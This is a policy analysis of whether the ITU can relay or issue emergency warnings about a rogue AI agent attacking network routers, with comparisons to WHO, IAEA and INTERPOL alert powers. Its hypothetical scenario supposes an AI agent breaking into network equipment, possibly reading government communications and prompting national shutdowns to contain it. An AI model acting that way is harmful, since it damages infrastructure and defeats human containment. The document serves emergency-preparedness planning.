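The staff's job would be much easier if the government wrote the warning and agreed to be named as its author. They could probably pass it on that Friday night. In one situation, when a country suspends its international telecommunication service, the ITU's treaties require the Secretary-General to tell all other member states immediately. It would be harder to find the right people so late on a Friday.

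### Why relaying needs less authority

When the ITU relays an alert, the government or agency that wrote it is responsible for the content. This answers much of the objection that a power to publish information does not include a power to give advice. If a government's alert advises operators to disconnect a type of router, that advice comes from the government, and the ITU only delivers it.

Delivering other people's documents is also an established part of the Secretary-General's work. The publishing provision, No. 98 of the ITU Convention, covers documents "communicated to the Union" as well as those ITU staff prepare. It presumably does not require her to forward everything the ITU receives, so someone still has to decide whether a message is worth relaying. But it is easier to defend a decision that a government's warning is worth relaying than a decision that the warning is correct.

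### When a country cuts its links

Under No. 182 of the ITU Constitution, a state may suspend international telecommunication service if it immediately notifies every other member state through the Secretary-General. Article 9 of the 2012 International Telecommunication Regulations, printed in ITU's *Final Acts of the World Conference on International Telecommunications* (2013), requires the Secretary-General to inform all the other states immediately, by the most appropriate means. The 1988 version, in ITU's *International Telecommunication Regulations* (1989), contains the same duty. Hill (2024), in *Overall considerations and detailed analysis*, points out that states that did not accept the 2012 version still have to follow the 1988 one.

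This is the clearest authority in the ITU's treaties for sending an urgent message. The Secretary-General does not have to consult anyone or decide whether the suspension was wise. The rule is also uncontroversial. The Russian Federation's *Provision-by-provision examination of sections of the International Telecommunication Regulations* (2021) concluded that it needed no change, and Hill objects only that it repeats parts of the Constitution and Convention.

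A country that disconnected itself to keep an AI agent out would therefore have its notice relayed to 193 other states. No. 182 also covers suspensions limited to certain countries or "certain kinds of correspondence", so a government could arguably block only log-ins to its routers from abroad and send notice of that. This looks contrived, but it would let a government have at least a short message relayed without anyone in Geneva having to decide whether to send it.

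The message might contain little information, because No. 182 requires a government to give notice of the suspension but not the reasons for it. If the government added a description of the attack, the Secretary-General would arguably have to forward only the part about the suspension. In practice she would have little reason to cut the rest, since removing a government's explanation would be more political than forwarding it.

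A government that prefers to keep its action quiet could instead rely on No. 181. This provision says states may cut off private telecommunications that appear dangerous to their security, and it does not require them to notify anyone. For example, a country that blocked only one cloud company's traffic could say it had acted under No. 181, and the ITU would have no notice to relay.

### How fast real notices travel

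The 15 April 2000 issue of the ITU's *Operational Bulletin*, a twice-monthly publication for administrations and network operators, lists, for example, a suspension of service by Deutsche Telekom in Germany (ITU, 2000). The listing refers to what appears to be an ITU circular telegram of 7 April, eight days earlier. These dates do not show how long the ITU took to send the telegram after hearing from Germany. But the listing shows that staff of the standards Bureau handled suspension notices as routine office work, which the Secretary-General did not have to do in person.

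The bulletin alone would be far too slow for an emergency, and it has become slower. In the spring of 2000, it closed to new information five to seven days before each issue. ITU (2024) lists deadlines 14 to 26 days before the issues from May 2024 to January 2025. A notice that arrived on 27 July 2024, the day after one deadline, would have waited 36 days to be published. ITU (2026) still lists a gap of 17 days for the issue of 1 June 2026. Only a separate message, like the telegram of 2000, can meet the duty to inform states "immediately".

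The system also depends on governments sending notices, and they may often fail to send them. On 8 January 2026, Iran began a nationwide blackout that reduced its connection to the global internet by about 98 per cent within 84 hours. *Internet shutdowns*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports that Iran has cited the ITU Constitution to justify its restrictions, but that it is unclear whether Iran notified other states as the Constitution requires.

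Many countries besides Iran have shut down the internet. *Internet shutdowns* (2022), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), cites a count of 931 shutdowns in 74 countries between 2016 and 2021. Many affected only one region or service, so No. 182 may not have applied to all of them. The office also found that authorities often refuse to acknowledge a shutdown or deny ordering it, and a government that denies a shutdown will not notify the other 193 ITU member states of it.

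A government trying to contain an AI agent would have better reasons to send a notice than one trying to silence protesters. Its neighbours would see the traffic stop within minutes anyway, and without an explanation they might suspect a cable fault or an attack. A government could also abuse the process by describing a political shutdown as AI containment, and the Secretary-General would still have to relay the notice. She could avoid appearing to endorse it by sending it under the government's name without comment.

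### Warnings from states that have not cut anything

Most governments that wanted to warn others would not have suspended any service, so the nearest rule for them is Article 10 of the 2012 regulations. Under that article, the Secretary-General "shall disseminate" administrative, operational or statistical information that others have provided about international telecommunication services. A list of routers under attack, with the signs of an intrusion, is operational information if the routers carry international traffic.

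Article 10 is weaker than the rule on suspensions in two ways. It requires the "most suitable and economical" means of communication, but not speed. It also requires the Secretary-General to act on the basis of decisions by the Council or a competent conference, and a sceptical government could say that neither has ever decided anything about AI alerts.

Resolution No. 7, which the 1988 conference adopted along with the regulations, partly answers this question. It directs the General Secretariat to distribute operational information "helpful to the smooth and efficient functioning" of international telecommunications, and allows the Secretary-General to create new publications for that purpose. She must take account of any instructions from the Council or a conference, but doesn't need an instruction for each publication. The resolution's examples include lists of telegraph offices and telex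 tables, so a government could reasonably doubt that the delegates had emergencies in mind. Still, alongside No. 98, the resolution is useful supporting evidence that staff could relay an alert.

Article 10 would not cover an AI danger that had no effect on networks. Even Hill, who wants member states to discuss AI under these regulations, accepts that many aspects of AI are outside the ITU's scope.

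Staff would rely mainly on No. 98 to pass on an alert from another international agency, because Article 10 is designed for information from states and network operators. Under No. 206 of the Constitution, the ITU should also cooperate with organisations that have related interests. Neither No. 98 nor No. 206 obliges the Secretary-General to relay an agency's alert, but she could easily explain doing so.

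### What priority would and would not do

Under No. 191 of the Constitution, international services must give "absolute priority" to messages concerning safety of life at sea, on land, in the air or in outer space. The same provision covers exceptionally urgent messages from the World Health Organization about epidemics. Under the regulations, operators must give safety-of-life messages this priority only where it is technically practicable.

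An AI alert would qualify if it concerned safety of life, whoever wrote it. A warning that an AI agent was disabling emergency phone numbers or air traffic communications would clearly qualify. The Friday-evening warning probably would not, because the government has reported intrusions into equipment but no danger to anyone's life. That could change within hours if the agent began shutting down the equipment.

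The clause on epidemics names only the World Health Organization (WHO). If a pathogen created with AI began to spread, the WHO's urgent messages would have priority because of the epidemic, whatever its origin. The ITU has no similar privilege for messages about AI.

Government messages have the next priority under No. 192, if the sender asks for it. The regulations define these as messages from heads of state, ministers, military commanders, diplomats, the UN Secretary-General and a few others. The ITU's own Secretary-General, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, is not on the list. On a congested network, a minister or an ambassador could therefore get priority for a warning when Bogdan-Martin could not get it for forwarding the same text, unless the text also concerned safety of life.

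Priority would make little difference when networks are working normally, because an email already crosses the world in seconds. It becomes valuable when networks are overloaded or damaged, which an attack on routers might well cause. Even then, it only speeds up delivery once somebody has decided to send the message, and does not help staff check the message or find someone to approve it.

### The Friday-evening scenario as a relay

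Suppose the government phones the ITU in Geneva at 18:00 on a Friday in winter with a finished, one-page warning in English and agrees to be named. The times below are estimates that assume the first call reaches someone who understands the warning.

| Geneva time | Step | What could delay it |
|---|---|---|
| 18:00–19:30 | Find an engineer and an official who can approve a letter | Nobody is on call |
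| 19:30–20:30 | Confirm that the warning comes from the government | The government's own systems may be compromised |
| 20:30–21:30 | Approve the relay, attach a covering note and choose the recipients | Argument over wording or over whom to leave out |
| 21:30 | Send the original text to all administrations | Out-of-date addresses |
| 21:30–03:00 | Check and send the translations | Too few translators |
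| From 21:30 | Phone administrations that have not acknowledged the message | It is night in much of the world |

#### Finding duty staff

It is unclear whether the ITU has anyone on duty around the clock who could handle such a call. The contact details in its 2026 bulletin are general telephone numbers and mailboxes for the headquarters and two of the Bureaux. A guard or an answering service may well pick up at night, but the caller needs someone who has a basic knowledge of computer networks and the Secretary-General's mobile number.

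If there is no duty officer, this step could take all weekend instead of 90 minutes. The caller's best alternative would be its own ambassador in Geneva, where most member states have a diplomatic mission. The ambassador is likely to know how to reach one of the five elected officials at home.

#### Authenticating the sender

Staff should call the government back on a number they already had, not one given in the message. A message from a genuine email account would prove little in this case, because the agent is breaking into network equipment and may be able to read or send messages from inside the government's systems. A familiar voice on the phone would not prove much more, because software can now imitate voices.

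An ambassador at the country's mission could confirm the text with the capital by a separate route and bring a signed copy to ITU headquarters in person. This would take perhaps an hour and would be very difficult for a program to fake. Digital signatures would be faster if governments and the ITU had exchanged keys beforehand.

Authentication settles only who sent the warning. A government can be perfectly genuine and still be mistaken about what is happening on its networks.

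#### Choosing recipients

The simplest choice is to send the warning to all member states at once. If staff left out a country because they suspected it of running the agent, they would be making a judgement that a relay is supposed to avoid. The disadvantage is that the people behind the attack may work for one of the recipients. The sender should decide whether to accept that risk before it asks the ITU for help, and leave out any detail it would not want an attacker to read.

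The ITU needs an address for every administration to send its circular letters, and it publishes changes as they occur, such as one for Luxembourg in the April 2000 bulletin. But these addresses are often office mailboxes that nobody reads at the weekend. It is not clear whether the ITU also has a phone number for each country that someone answers at night. National cybersecurity response teams are more likely to have someone on duty then, and the ITU staff who help countries set up these teams should know how to reach many of them.

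#### Translating

The ITU Constitution (No. 172) requires the ITU to publish its documents in equivalent versions in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. No. 174 allows fewer languages only for discussions at meetings. Read strictly, these rules would delay the warning until all six versions were ready.

There are two good reasons not to read the rules so strictly. They apply to texts "of the Union", and a government's warning is still the government's text when the ITU attaches it to a letter. Practice is also more flexible. For example, the secretariat posted the Council's June 2020 ballot in English days before the other language versions.

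Under No. 173, the French text prevails if versions differ, which is another reason to keep the warning separate from the ITU's own documents. If the warning counted as an ITU text, a rushed French translation could override the English original written by the government's engineers. If the translator mistakenly rendered "consider disconnecting" as "disconnect", the official advice would be to disconnect.

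Staff could avoid most of these problems by sending the original at 21:30 under a short covering note that the ITU had translated into all six languages in advance. The note would name the sender and state that the ITU had confirmed the source but not the content. Machine translation could produce draft translations of the warning itself within minutes, but someone who knows both the language and the subject would have to check each one before it went out.

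#### Reaching administrations at night

When the message leaves Geneva at 21:30 on Friday, it is mid-afternoon in Washington, 23:30 in Nairobi, 2:00 on Saturday in Delhi and 5:30 in Tokyo. Ministries in the Americas might act on it the same day. Offices in Egypt and Saudi Arabia, where the weekend is Friday and Saturday, would reopen on Sunday, a day before those in Europe.

Phone calls would help with the rest. Four people making five-minute calls would need about four hours to ring 193 administrations once, and many calls would go unanswered. Still, the text could be in every mailbox by Friday night, and a fair number of engineers could have it by Saturday, within the couple of days that defenders had in the PHP case.

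### Who warns the public?

The warning would go to administrations, not directly to the public. National authorities decide whether to alert people in their country. The ITU's role in Early Warnings for All follows the same division of work. The UN launched the programme in 2022 to protect everyone on Earth with warning systems for storms, floods and similar hazards by the end of 2027. The ITU leads the work on getting warnings to people, while other agencies lead on understanding risks, forecasting and preparedness.

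Under the programme, the ITU helps countries set up systems such as cell broadcast, which sends a message to every mobile phone in an area at once. A national authority writes and sends the message through the country's own phone companies. The ITU does not operate these systems and could not use them to send an AI alert from Geneva.

The programme could still be useful in an AI emergency. It promotes the Common Alerting Protocol, a standard format for warnings that the ITU has adopted as Recommendation X.1303. The format has fields for the sender, urgency, severity, certainty and expiry time, and it can carry the same warning in several languages. Its designers had hazards like hurricanes in mind, but a government could use the same fields to describe an attack on routers.

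In the Friday-evening attack, most governments would have little reason to alert the public, because householders cannot repair an operator's routers. But if the agent disabled emergency numbers, an authority might want to tell people which number to call instead, and it would have to do so before disconnecting the affected networks. OHCHR warns that shutdowns can make it impossible to alert people to danger, and a shutdown meant to contain an AI agent could have the same effect.

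### A false or disputed alert

Careful authentication should stop most false alerts sent by impostors. Under No. 201 of the Constitution, states already agree to prevent false distress and safety signals and to help locate the stations that send them. That provision is in the chapter on radio and would not apply to a forged email, but a government would find it hard to argue against similar cooperation on forged emails.

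A sincere mistake is harder to prevent, because staff who relay a warning do not check whether it is true, but they can make such mistakes easier to correct. The rules on suspension are a good model. A state must report both the suspension and the return to normal conditions, and the Secretary-General must relay both. Staff could likewise promise to send any correction to an alert to the same recipients, by the same route and just as fast.

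The covering note would not protect the ITU completely. A ministry that had shut down equipment for nothing after a relayed alert might be less willing to act on the ITU's next message. This is a reason to authenticate alerts carefully, but not to investigate each claim before relaying it, because an investigation would take days and make the ITU partly responsible for the content.

### Two states that contradict each other

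Suppose the warning says that the agent is running in a neighbouring country's data centre, and that country calls this a lie. Staff cannot tell on a Friday night who is right. If they refuse to relay the warning, they in effect let the accused state veto it, but if they delete the accusation, they would be editing a government's text.

Staff could ask the sender to split its message in two. The first part would describe the attack and how to stop it, and could go out at once, so engineers would not have to wait for anything useful to them. The second part would contain the accusation and could go separately, since No. 190 of the Constitution already provides for states to inform one another about breaches of the ITU's treaties.

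If the sender refused, the Secretary-General could decline to relay the accusation, since no rule clearly obliges her to do so. She could instead relay the full text and offer to relay the accused state's reply in the same way. That would be reasonably fair if she would do the same for any member state, but it would encourage governments to present ordinary quarrels as emergencies, and staff would soon have to decide which ones qualified. Declining the accusation while offering to send the technical part would be safer.

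The Secretary-General would have to relay notices of suspension even if they contradicted each other, for example if one state announced that it had cut its link with a neighbour and the neighbour replied that it had cut the link first.

### An alert from a company

The first organisation to notice a dangerous AI agent may well be the company that built it or the operator whose network it attacked. The treaties treat the two differently.

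Under Article 10 of the 2012 regulations, a network operator may send operational information directly to the Secretary-General if its government has authorised this, and she must then distribute it. The 1988 version refers to information from "administrations", and a footnote extends that word to recognised private operators without mentioning separate permission. A recognised private operator in a country that still follows the 1988 version could therefore argue that its government's recognition is enough.

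An AI developer does not normally provide international telecommunication services to the public, so neither version would help it. Its quickest route would be to persuade a government to send the warning, preferably its own, which could question the company's engineers and would then take responsibility for the content. If no government agreed in time, the ITU could publish the company's findings only if it judged them credible itself, as it did with Kaspersky Lab's in 2012, and it would then in practice be issuing its own alert.

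## How did other international agencies get the power to warn?

Three other international secretariats can send urgent warnings, and they gained that power in different ways. The WHO issued global alerts about a disease in 2003 before any rule clearly allowed it to, and governments approved the practice afterwards. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, governments gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) a duty to pass on news of nuclear accidents, and after Fukushima in 2011 they added a duty to analyse them. INTERPOL, the international police organisation, warns police forces under rules that its members adopted in advance. Only the WHO's history suggests that ITU officials could act first and be authorised later, and the WHO had advantages that the ITU lacks.

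### SARS: the alerts of March 2003

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) was a new lung disease that first appeared in southern China in November 2002. WHO's *Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)* (2003), written during the outbreak, dates China's first official report of 305 cases and five deaths in Guangdong province to 11 February 2003. On 28 February, Carlo Urbani, a WHO doctor in Hanoi, told the regional office about several patients with unexplained pneumonia. By 11 March, at least 20 hospital workers in Hanoi and 23 in Hong Kong were ill.

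The WHO issued a global alert on 12 March, 12 days after Urbani's report. In the alert, WHO (2003) named Viet Nam, Hong Kong and Guangdong, described the symptoms and advised hospitals to isolate patients. It also admitted that nobody had found a link between the outbreaks in Hanoi and Hong Kong.

The WHO issued a stronger alert on Saturday, 15 March. At 2 a.m. Geneva time, Singapore told the WHO that a doctor who had treated patients there had fallen ill and was flying home from New York. The WHO identified the flight, and the doctor went into isolation during a stopover in Frankfurt. Later that morning the WHO decided to issue an emergency travel advisory, citing five reasons: the cause was unknown, health workers and patients' families were at great risk, no drug seemed to work, many patients had deteriorated quickly, and the disease had apparently reached North America and Europe.

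The WHO therefore acted within hours and on incomplete evidence. *Global Risk Governance in Health* says the first risk assessment was made in "nearly complete ignorance about the disease" and attributes both alerts to fear of an influenza pandemic. On 2 April the WHO advised people to consider postponing trips to Hong Kong and Guangdong. According to PBS NewsHour's *Travel Warning Issued Due to Flu-Like Illness* (2003), the WHO had never before issued such advice because of a disease.

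### Did the WHO have the authority?

In *Developments involving SARS, International Law, and Infectious Disease Control*, Fidler (2003) concluded that the WHO's authority to issue the global alerts was unclear. The International Health Regulations, the WHO's binding rules on the spread of disease, required governments to report only a few diseases and did not mention global alerts. Fidler found no power to issue them in the WHO's Constitution either. Article 2 of the Constitution does give the WHO the function of providing "information, counsel and assistance" on health, which is a better basis for advice than the ITU's task of publishing information.

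The WHO also had some earlier support from its members, who in 2001 had approved its use of unofficial sources, such as news media, to learn about outbreaks. That decision did not settle whether the WHO could warn the world about them.

Governments mostly accepted the alerts. Only Canada protested. It disputed the WHO's advice against travel to Toronto but did not deny that the WHO could give it.

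In a resolution adopted on 28 May 2003, 77 days after the first alert, the World Health Assembly (the yearly meeting of the WHO's member states) asked the Director-General to take unofficial reports into account and to alert other countries to serious threats "after informing the government concerned". The Director-General therefore had to tell the affected government but did not need its permission.

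Governments were evidently less willing to let the WHO inspect outbreaks than to let it publish warnings. The secretariat had proposed that WHO teams could investigate an outbreak on the spot after only informing the government. The Assembly instead required the WHO to collaborate with national authorities, who could still keep its staff out. The WHO had waited until 2 April 2003 for permission to visit Guangdong.

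WHO's *Key step forward on International Health Rules* (2003) presents the resolution as confirming authority the organisation already had, at least to check unofficial reports. This interpretation suited the WHO. Fidler is more careful and says the resolution gave global alerts important political recognition but was not binding law. The resolution also asked the WHO to develop the criteria for future alerts jointly with governments.

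### The International Health Regulations

Governments wrote the new powers into the binding 2005 version of the Regulations, which took effect in 2007, more than four years after the SARS alerts. They amended the Regulations again in 2024. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the amended text, which has applied to most states since 19 September 2025.

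Under Article 4 of the Regulations, each state must have a national contact office that the WHO can reach at all times, and the WHO must have equivalent offices. Both sides keep their contact details up to date and confirm them every year.

A government that discovers a possible international emergency on its territory must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing it (Article 6). Under Article 9, the WHO may also use reports from other sources, but it must consult the government concerned and try to verify the report before acting on it. The WHO may keep a source confidential only where there is good reason.

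The government must reply within 24 hours and provide whatever public health information it has (Article 10). The WHO then offers to help assess the danger. If the government refuses, the WHO "should" share what it knows with other states when the risk is serious enough. The 2024 amendments changed this word from "may" to "should". The change makes it harder for WHO officials to stay silent to avoid a quarrel, although they must still take the government's views into account.

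Article 11 requires the WHO to send states the information they need to respond, in confidence and as soon as possible. However, the WHO generally may not share a government's own notification with other states until, for example, the disease has spread internationally or the affected state cannot contain it. It may release the information to the public only if other information about the event is already public and people need an authoritative account. These limits slow some warnings, but without them governments might be less willing to report.

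Under Article 12, the Director-General decides whether an event is a "public health emergency of international concern", the main form of international health alert. The Director-General first consults the affected state. If they cannot agree within 48 hours, the Director-General seeks advice from the Emergency Committee, a panel of outside experts, and then makes the final decision. An affected state can therefore delay the declaration for a few days but cannot veto it. The health measures that the Director-General then recommends are not binding and expire after three months unless renewed.

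The 2024 amendments added a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency", which the Director-General declares by the same procedure. But governments rejected a proposal for an "early action alert" for events that were not yet international emergencies. Eleven states also rejected the amendments as a whole. Seven said their parliaments had to approve new obligations first, and the other four, Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States, appear to have had political objections, mostly about sovereignty. Even in health, where the WHO's role is well established, some governments resist giving its secretariat more power.

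### A declaration on a Sunday: Ebola in May 2026

The WHO used Article 12 unusually quickly in 2026. Uganda reported two confirmed cases of Ebola in its capital on 15 and 16 May, in people who had travelled from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Early on 17 May, the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an international emergency. He told journalists three days later that no Director-General had previously done so before convening the Emergency Committee (WHO, 2026).

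Tedros had consulted the health ministers of both countries, and neither objected. When the affected states agree, Article 12 requires the committee's views only on the recommended health measures, so he could declare the emergency before the committee met. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him. On 22 May, WHO published *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) with the temporary recommendations.

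WHO's declaration, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), originally listed a confirmed case in Kinshasa, the Congolese capital, but a further test was negative. WHO corrected the text the same day and published the old and new wording side by side. The mistake did little damage because the grounds for declaring an emergency did not depend on the Kinshasa case.

This example shows how fast a secretariat can act over a weekend when it has rules, staff on the ground and cooperative governments. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if the affected state denied the danger. The WHO would then have to allow up to 48 hours for consultation and convene the committee, so a warning in that form could easily take three or four days. The WHO could still send states confidential information in the meantime.

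### The IAEA: a duty to pass on the message

The IAEA's main warning duty is much closer to relaying an alert. States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion spread radioactive material across Europe. It applies to accidents whose radioactive releases could affect the safety of another country.

Article 2 of the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires the state where the accident happens to notify the IAEA and the countries at risk "forthwith", though it can contact those countries through the agency. Under Article 4, published in the United Nations Treaty Series, the IAEA must then "forthwith" inform its member states, the other parties to the convention and relevant international organisations. The IAEA does not have to decide whether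 the notice is justified, and neither does the ITU's Secretary-General when a country suspends its telecommunication service.

This arrangement is weak because the IAEA has nothing to relay until a government notifies it. Article 3 lets states report other nuclear accidents voluntarily, so a government that is unsure whether radiation will cross a border can treat reporting even a grave accident as optional.

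#### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in Japan. According to IAEA (2011), Japan provided information under the voluntary Article 3. The IAEA already had a 24-hour contact point and an emergency centre, so it did not have to look for duty staff.

The agency nonetheless faced criticism for being slow. Scientific American's *Nuclear Agency Faces Reform Calls* reports that it was in touch with Japanese regulators within hours of the earthquake. After an explosion at a reactor the next day, it posted brief statements on its website. Experts who spoke to the journal *Nature* agreed that it had to deal with emergencies faster.

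Some of the criticism was about a job that states had not given the agency. Denis Flory, then its head of nuclear safety, told NucNet in *INES Did Not Play Its Part in Fukushima-Daiichi Communications* that before September 2011 its job was just to relay information about nuclear incidents. An agency that only relays information can't be faster or more informative than the government supplying it, and Japan's government was struggling to find out what was happening inside the reactors.

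In September 2011, six months after the accident, the IAEA's 151 member states endorsed an action plan that widened this role. The secretariat must now explain the possible consequences of a nuclear emergency to governments and the public. This includes analysing the available information and giving a "prognosis of possible scenarios", as quoted in an IAEA presentation. The plan is a political commitment and did not amend the 1986 convention. Under the plan, the prognosis depends on the evidence and on what member states are able to provide, so a government that withholds data can still leave the agency with little to analyse.

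The IAEA's experience with Fukushima suggests that relaying governments' messages may not be enough for the ITU. If ITU staff passed on a government's message about an AI agent, ministries and journalists would soon ask whether the ITU believed it and what would happen next. The ITU could accurately answer that it only delivers messages, but that answer probably would not satisfy them for long.

### INTERPOL: warnings that the secretariat can start itself

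INTERPOL connects the police forces of 196 countries and sends them colour-coded notices. The best known is the red notice, a request to locate and provisionally arrest a wanted person. The secretariat can publish one only if a national police bureau or an international body with powers of prosecution, such as a criminal court, asks for it.

Two other kinds of INTERPOL notice are closer to an AI alert. An orange notice warns of an event, person, object or process that poses an imminent danger, and a purple notice describes criminals' methods and tools. INTERPOL's Rules on the Processing of Data, which its members adopted in 2011, allow the secretariat to publish notices on request or on its own initiative, without a vote by members on each one.

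In April 2020, INTERPOL's cybercrime staff detected a rise in attempts to infect hospitals with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until someone pays. INTERPOL warned police in all its member countries, 194 at the time, with a purple notice. That December it used an orange notice to warn them that organised criminals might target COVID-19 vaccines.

The secretariat must check that each notice complies with INTERPOL's rules before publishing it. The most important limit is Article 3 of INTERPOL's Constitution, which forbids activities of a political, military, religious or racial character. After publication, people named in a notice can complain to an independent body, the Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files, which can order the secretariat to delete their data. The commission has up to nine months to decide a deletion request. It deals with personal data, so it would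 have little to review in a notice that described malware and named nobody.

In the Friday-evening case, INTERPOL could probably warn police that night about the attacks on network equipment, because breaking into routers is a crime in most countries. The notice would go to police bureaux, which would then have to find the right regulators and operators. If the evidence pointed to a government's military, Article 3 could stop INTERPOL from going further.

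### How the three agencies compare

| | WHO | IAEA | INTERPOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Binding health regulations | Binding convention of 1986; political action plan of 2011 | Constitution and data rules adopted by members |
| Who can start a warning | The Director-General, using official or unofficial reports | The state that reports an accident; the secretariat may add analysis | A police bureau, an authorised international body or the secretariat, but not the secretariat for red notices |
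| Time limits | 24 hours for a state to notify or reply; 48 hours to agree on an emergency | "Forthwith", with no number of hours | None for publishing a warning |
| Can the affected state block it? | No, but the WHO must consult it | Not once it has notified, but it can stay silent | No, but a country controls the data it supplies |
| Who checks afterwards | Emergency Committee and the yearly Assembly | Member states, through the agency's governing bodies | The independent commission, for personal data |

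None of the three agencies needs all its member states to approve an individual warning. Each agency's members also broadly accept its responsibility for a particular subject, and each agency can reach officials who deal with that subject at any hour.

### Does SARS help the ITU?

One can argue from SARS that an emergency can justify a warning that no rule clearly provides for, and that governments will accept the warning if it proves useful. This argument has some force for the ITU. Bogdan-Martin's power to publish telecommunication information arguably gives her a firmer starting point than the WHO had, and a government that condemned a careful, accurate warning about router attacks would have to explain why it objected to receiving it.

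But the WHO had much better evidence than the ITU would have on Friday evening. It had teams in Hanoi, Hong Kong and Beijing, and one of its own doctors had seen the patients in Hanoi. By 15 March it had also heard from Canada and Singapore. The ITU would have one government's records and some second-hand reports.

The WHO's expertise also mattered. Its staff did not know what caused SARS, but they recognised a dangerous pattern when hospital workers fell ill in several cities. They had plenty of practice, because the WHO and its partners had investigated 538 outbreaks in 132 countries between January 1998 and March 2002. The WHO also used a Canadian system that scanned more than 950 news feeds and discussion groups for signs of new outbreaks. ITU engineers could recognise a pattern if several countries reported the same kind of break-in, but the ITU has no comparable record of investigating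 break-ins.

Few governments doubted that an international epidemic fell within the WHO's remit, but many would question whether an AI emergency falls within the ITU's. The WHO's SARS warnings are therefore a reasonable precedent for an ITU warning about attacks on routers, but a poor one for a warning about an AI danger that does not affect networks.

It also helped that the WHO was right. SARS spread to about 30 countries, and the WHO credited its alert with helping most of those that imported cases to contain them. Governments approved the power to warn after seeing a warning work. They might have reacted differently if the disease had faded by itself after the travel advice had cost airlines and hotels a lot of money. Canada's protest over Toronto suggests that support can weaken quickly when a warning is expensive for a particular country.

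Governments find it much easier to tolerate a single warning than to authorise future ones. Member states tolerated the ITU's warning about Flame in 2012, but there is no sign that they responded by giving officials a clear power to issue such warnings.

The WHO could also get political approval quickly because the World Health Assembly met that May, whereas the ITU's next Plenipotentiary Conference is not until 2030. If Bogdan-Martin relied on retroactive approval, she might have to defend the warning for almost four years before the full membership could decide whether she was entitled to send it.

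## What holds ITU officials back from using the powers they have?

Bogdan-Martin probably has the power to send a short, factual warning about attacks on network equipment, but she would have to be willing to use it. The ITU's treaties protect its officials from government orders, but they also let governments elect those officials and control their budget. Many governments do not want the ITU to do more on cybersecurity or AI. Re-election will be a weak restraint on Bogdan-Martin from January 2027, when her last term as Secretary-General begins. The dispute over the ITU's role and the lack of money for emergency work will probably restrain her more.

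### The independence clauses

Nos. 150 and 151 of the ITU Constitution protect officials from government instructions and influence. No. 151 also forbids influence by Sector Members, the companies and other organisations that take part in the ITU's technical work, so an AI developer that was a Sector Member could not properly press Bogdan-Martin to keep quiet about its product.

Neither clause contains a penalty, and influence is hard to distinguish from information. A minister who phoned Bogdan-Martin on Friday evening and told her not to send the warning would breach No. 151. If the minister instead said that the reports were mistaken and that engineers would explain on Monday, the call would look like ordinary cooperation but might stop the warning just as effectively.

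The remaining protections are also incomplete. Under No. 153, governments should avoid recalling a national who holds one of the five top posts, but only "as far as possible". No. 152 bars officials and staff from having a financial interest in any enterprise "concerned with telecommunications". It does not mention AI companies, so it is unclear whether an official could own shares in one.

### Elections and re-election

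Candidates for the five top posts need a nomination from their own government (Nos. 26 and 62) and then a majority in a secret ballot of member states. An official who wants a second term therefore has more reason to avoid offending their own government than any other, because it can end the candidacy by declining to nominate them.

Member states filled all five posts in Doha in November 2026. *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* (Alexander, 2026) lists the winners. An official may be re-elected to the same post only once, so only three of the five winners can run for theirs again.

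| Post | Official from January 2027 | Country | Can seek the same post in 2030? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary-General | Doreen Bogdan-Martin | United States | No |
| Deputy Secretary-General | Adel Darwish | Bahrain | Yes |
| Radio director | Eric Fournier | France | Yes |
| Standards director | Seizo Onoe | Japan | No |
| Development director | Nele Leosk | Estonia | Yes |

Sitting officials can lose re-election. Leosk defeated the incumbent, Cosmas Zavazava of Zimbabwe, in what Alexander calls a stunning upset. The other directors will have noticed, although nothing suggests that Zavazava lost because of a warning.

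Bogdan-Martin won re-election with 164 of 173 votes, but she had no challenger, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. The result is therefore weak evidence that governments would back her in a controversy. More importantly, she cannot run for the post again.

The ITU's past behaviour fits the idea that officials are bolder in their last term, though there are few cases. Touré was in his second and last term when the ITU warned about Flame in 2012, and so was Zhao when he launched the network platform in 2020. Maniewicz signed the cautious navigation circular in July 2022, about three months before member states voted on his second term as radio director. But the Radio Regulations Board had ordered that circular, so it is weak evidence of his own inclinations.

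Officials may also want a different post. APT's *Limiting the possibility of elected officials to serve more than two terms* proposed a limit of two terms across all five elected posts combined, but member states did not adopt it. Bogdan-Martin ran the Development Bureau before she became Secretary-General, and she will have served three terms by the end of 2030. Touré and Zhao also ran Bureaux before becoming Secretary-General. A director who hopes to succeed Bogdan-Martin in 2030 has a reason to avoid offending governments even in a last term as director. Bogdan-Martin might also want a later job that depends on American support.

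Governments can also try to remove an official mid-term. The members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons unanimously re-elected its director-general, José Bustani, in 2000, then dismissed him in April 2002 at the urging of the United States. The International Labour Organization's administrative tribunal ruled the next year that the dismissal was unlawful, but Bustani did not get the job back.

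Dismissing a Secretary-General would be harder at the ITU. Its treaties explain how to fill a vacant post but include no apparent procedure for dismissal. Presumably only the Plenipotentiary Conference could do it, and 130 states would have to agree to hold an extraordinary one. A single government could not arrange that alone, though a powerful one could make the attempt unpleasant for the Secretary-General.

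### Money

Member states set the ITU's financial limits at each Plenipotentiary Conference (Constitution No. 51), and the Council approves a budget every two years. Under No. 160, each state chooses how many fixed-value units to contribute. Cutting its contribution looks like an easy way for a state to punish officials for an unwelcome warning.

A government could punish the ITU for a warning by cutting its contribution, but the cut would be slow and limited. States choose their contribution levels at a Plenipotentiary Conference (No. 161), and a new level applies only from the first two-year budget after the conference (No. 163). A state that pays three units or more generally may not cut its contribution by more than about 15 per cent (No. 165). A government angered by a warning in 2027 would have to wait for the conference in 2030, and its cut would probably take effect in 2032.

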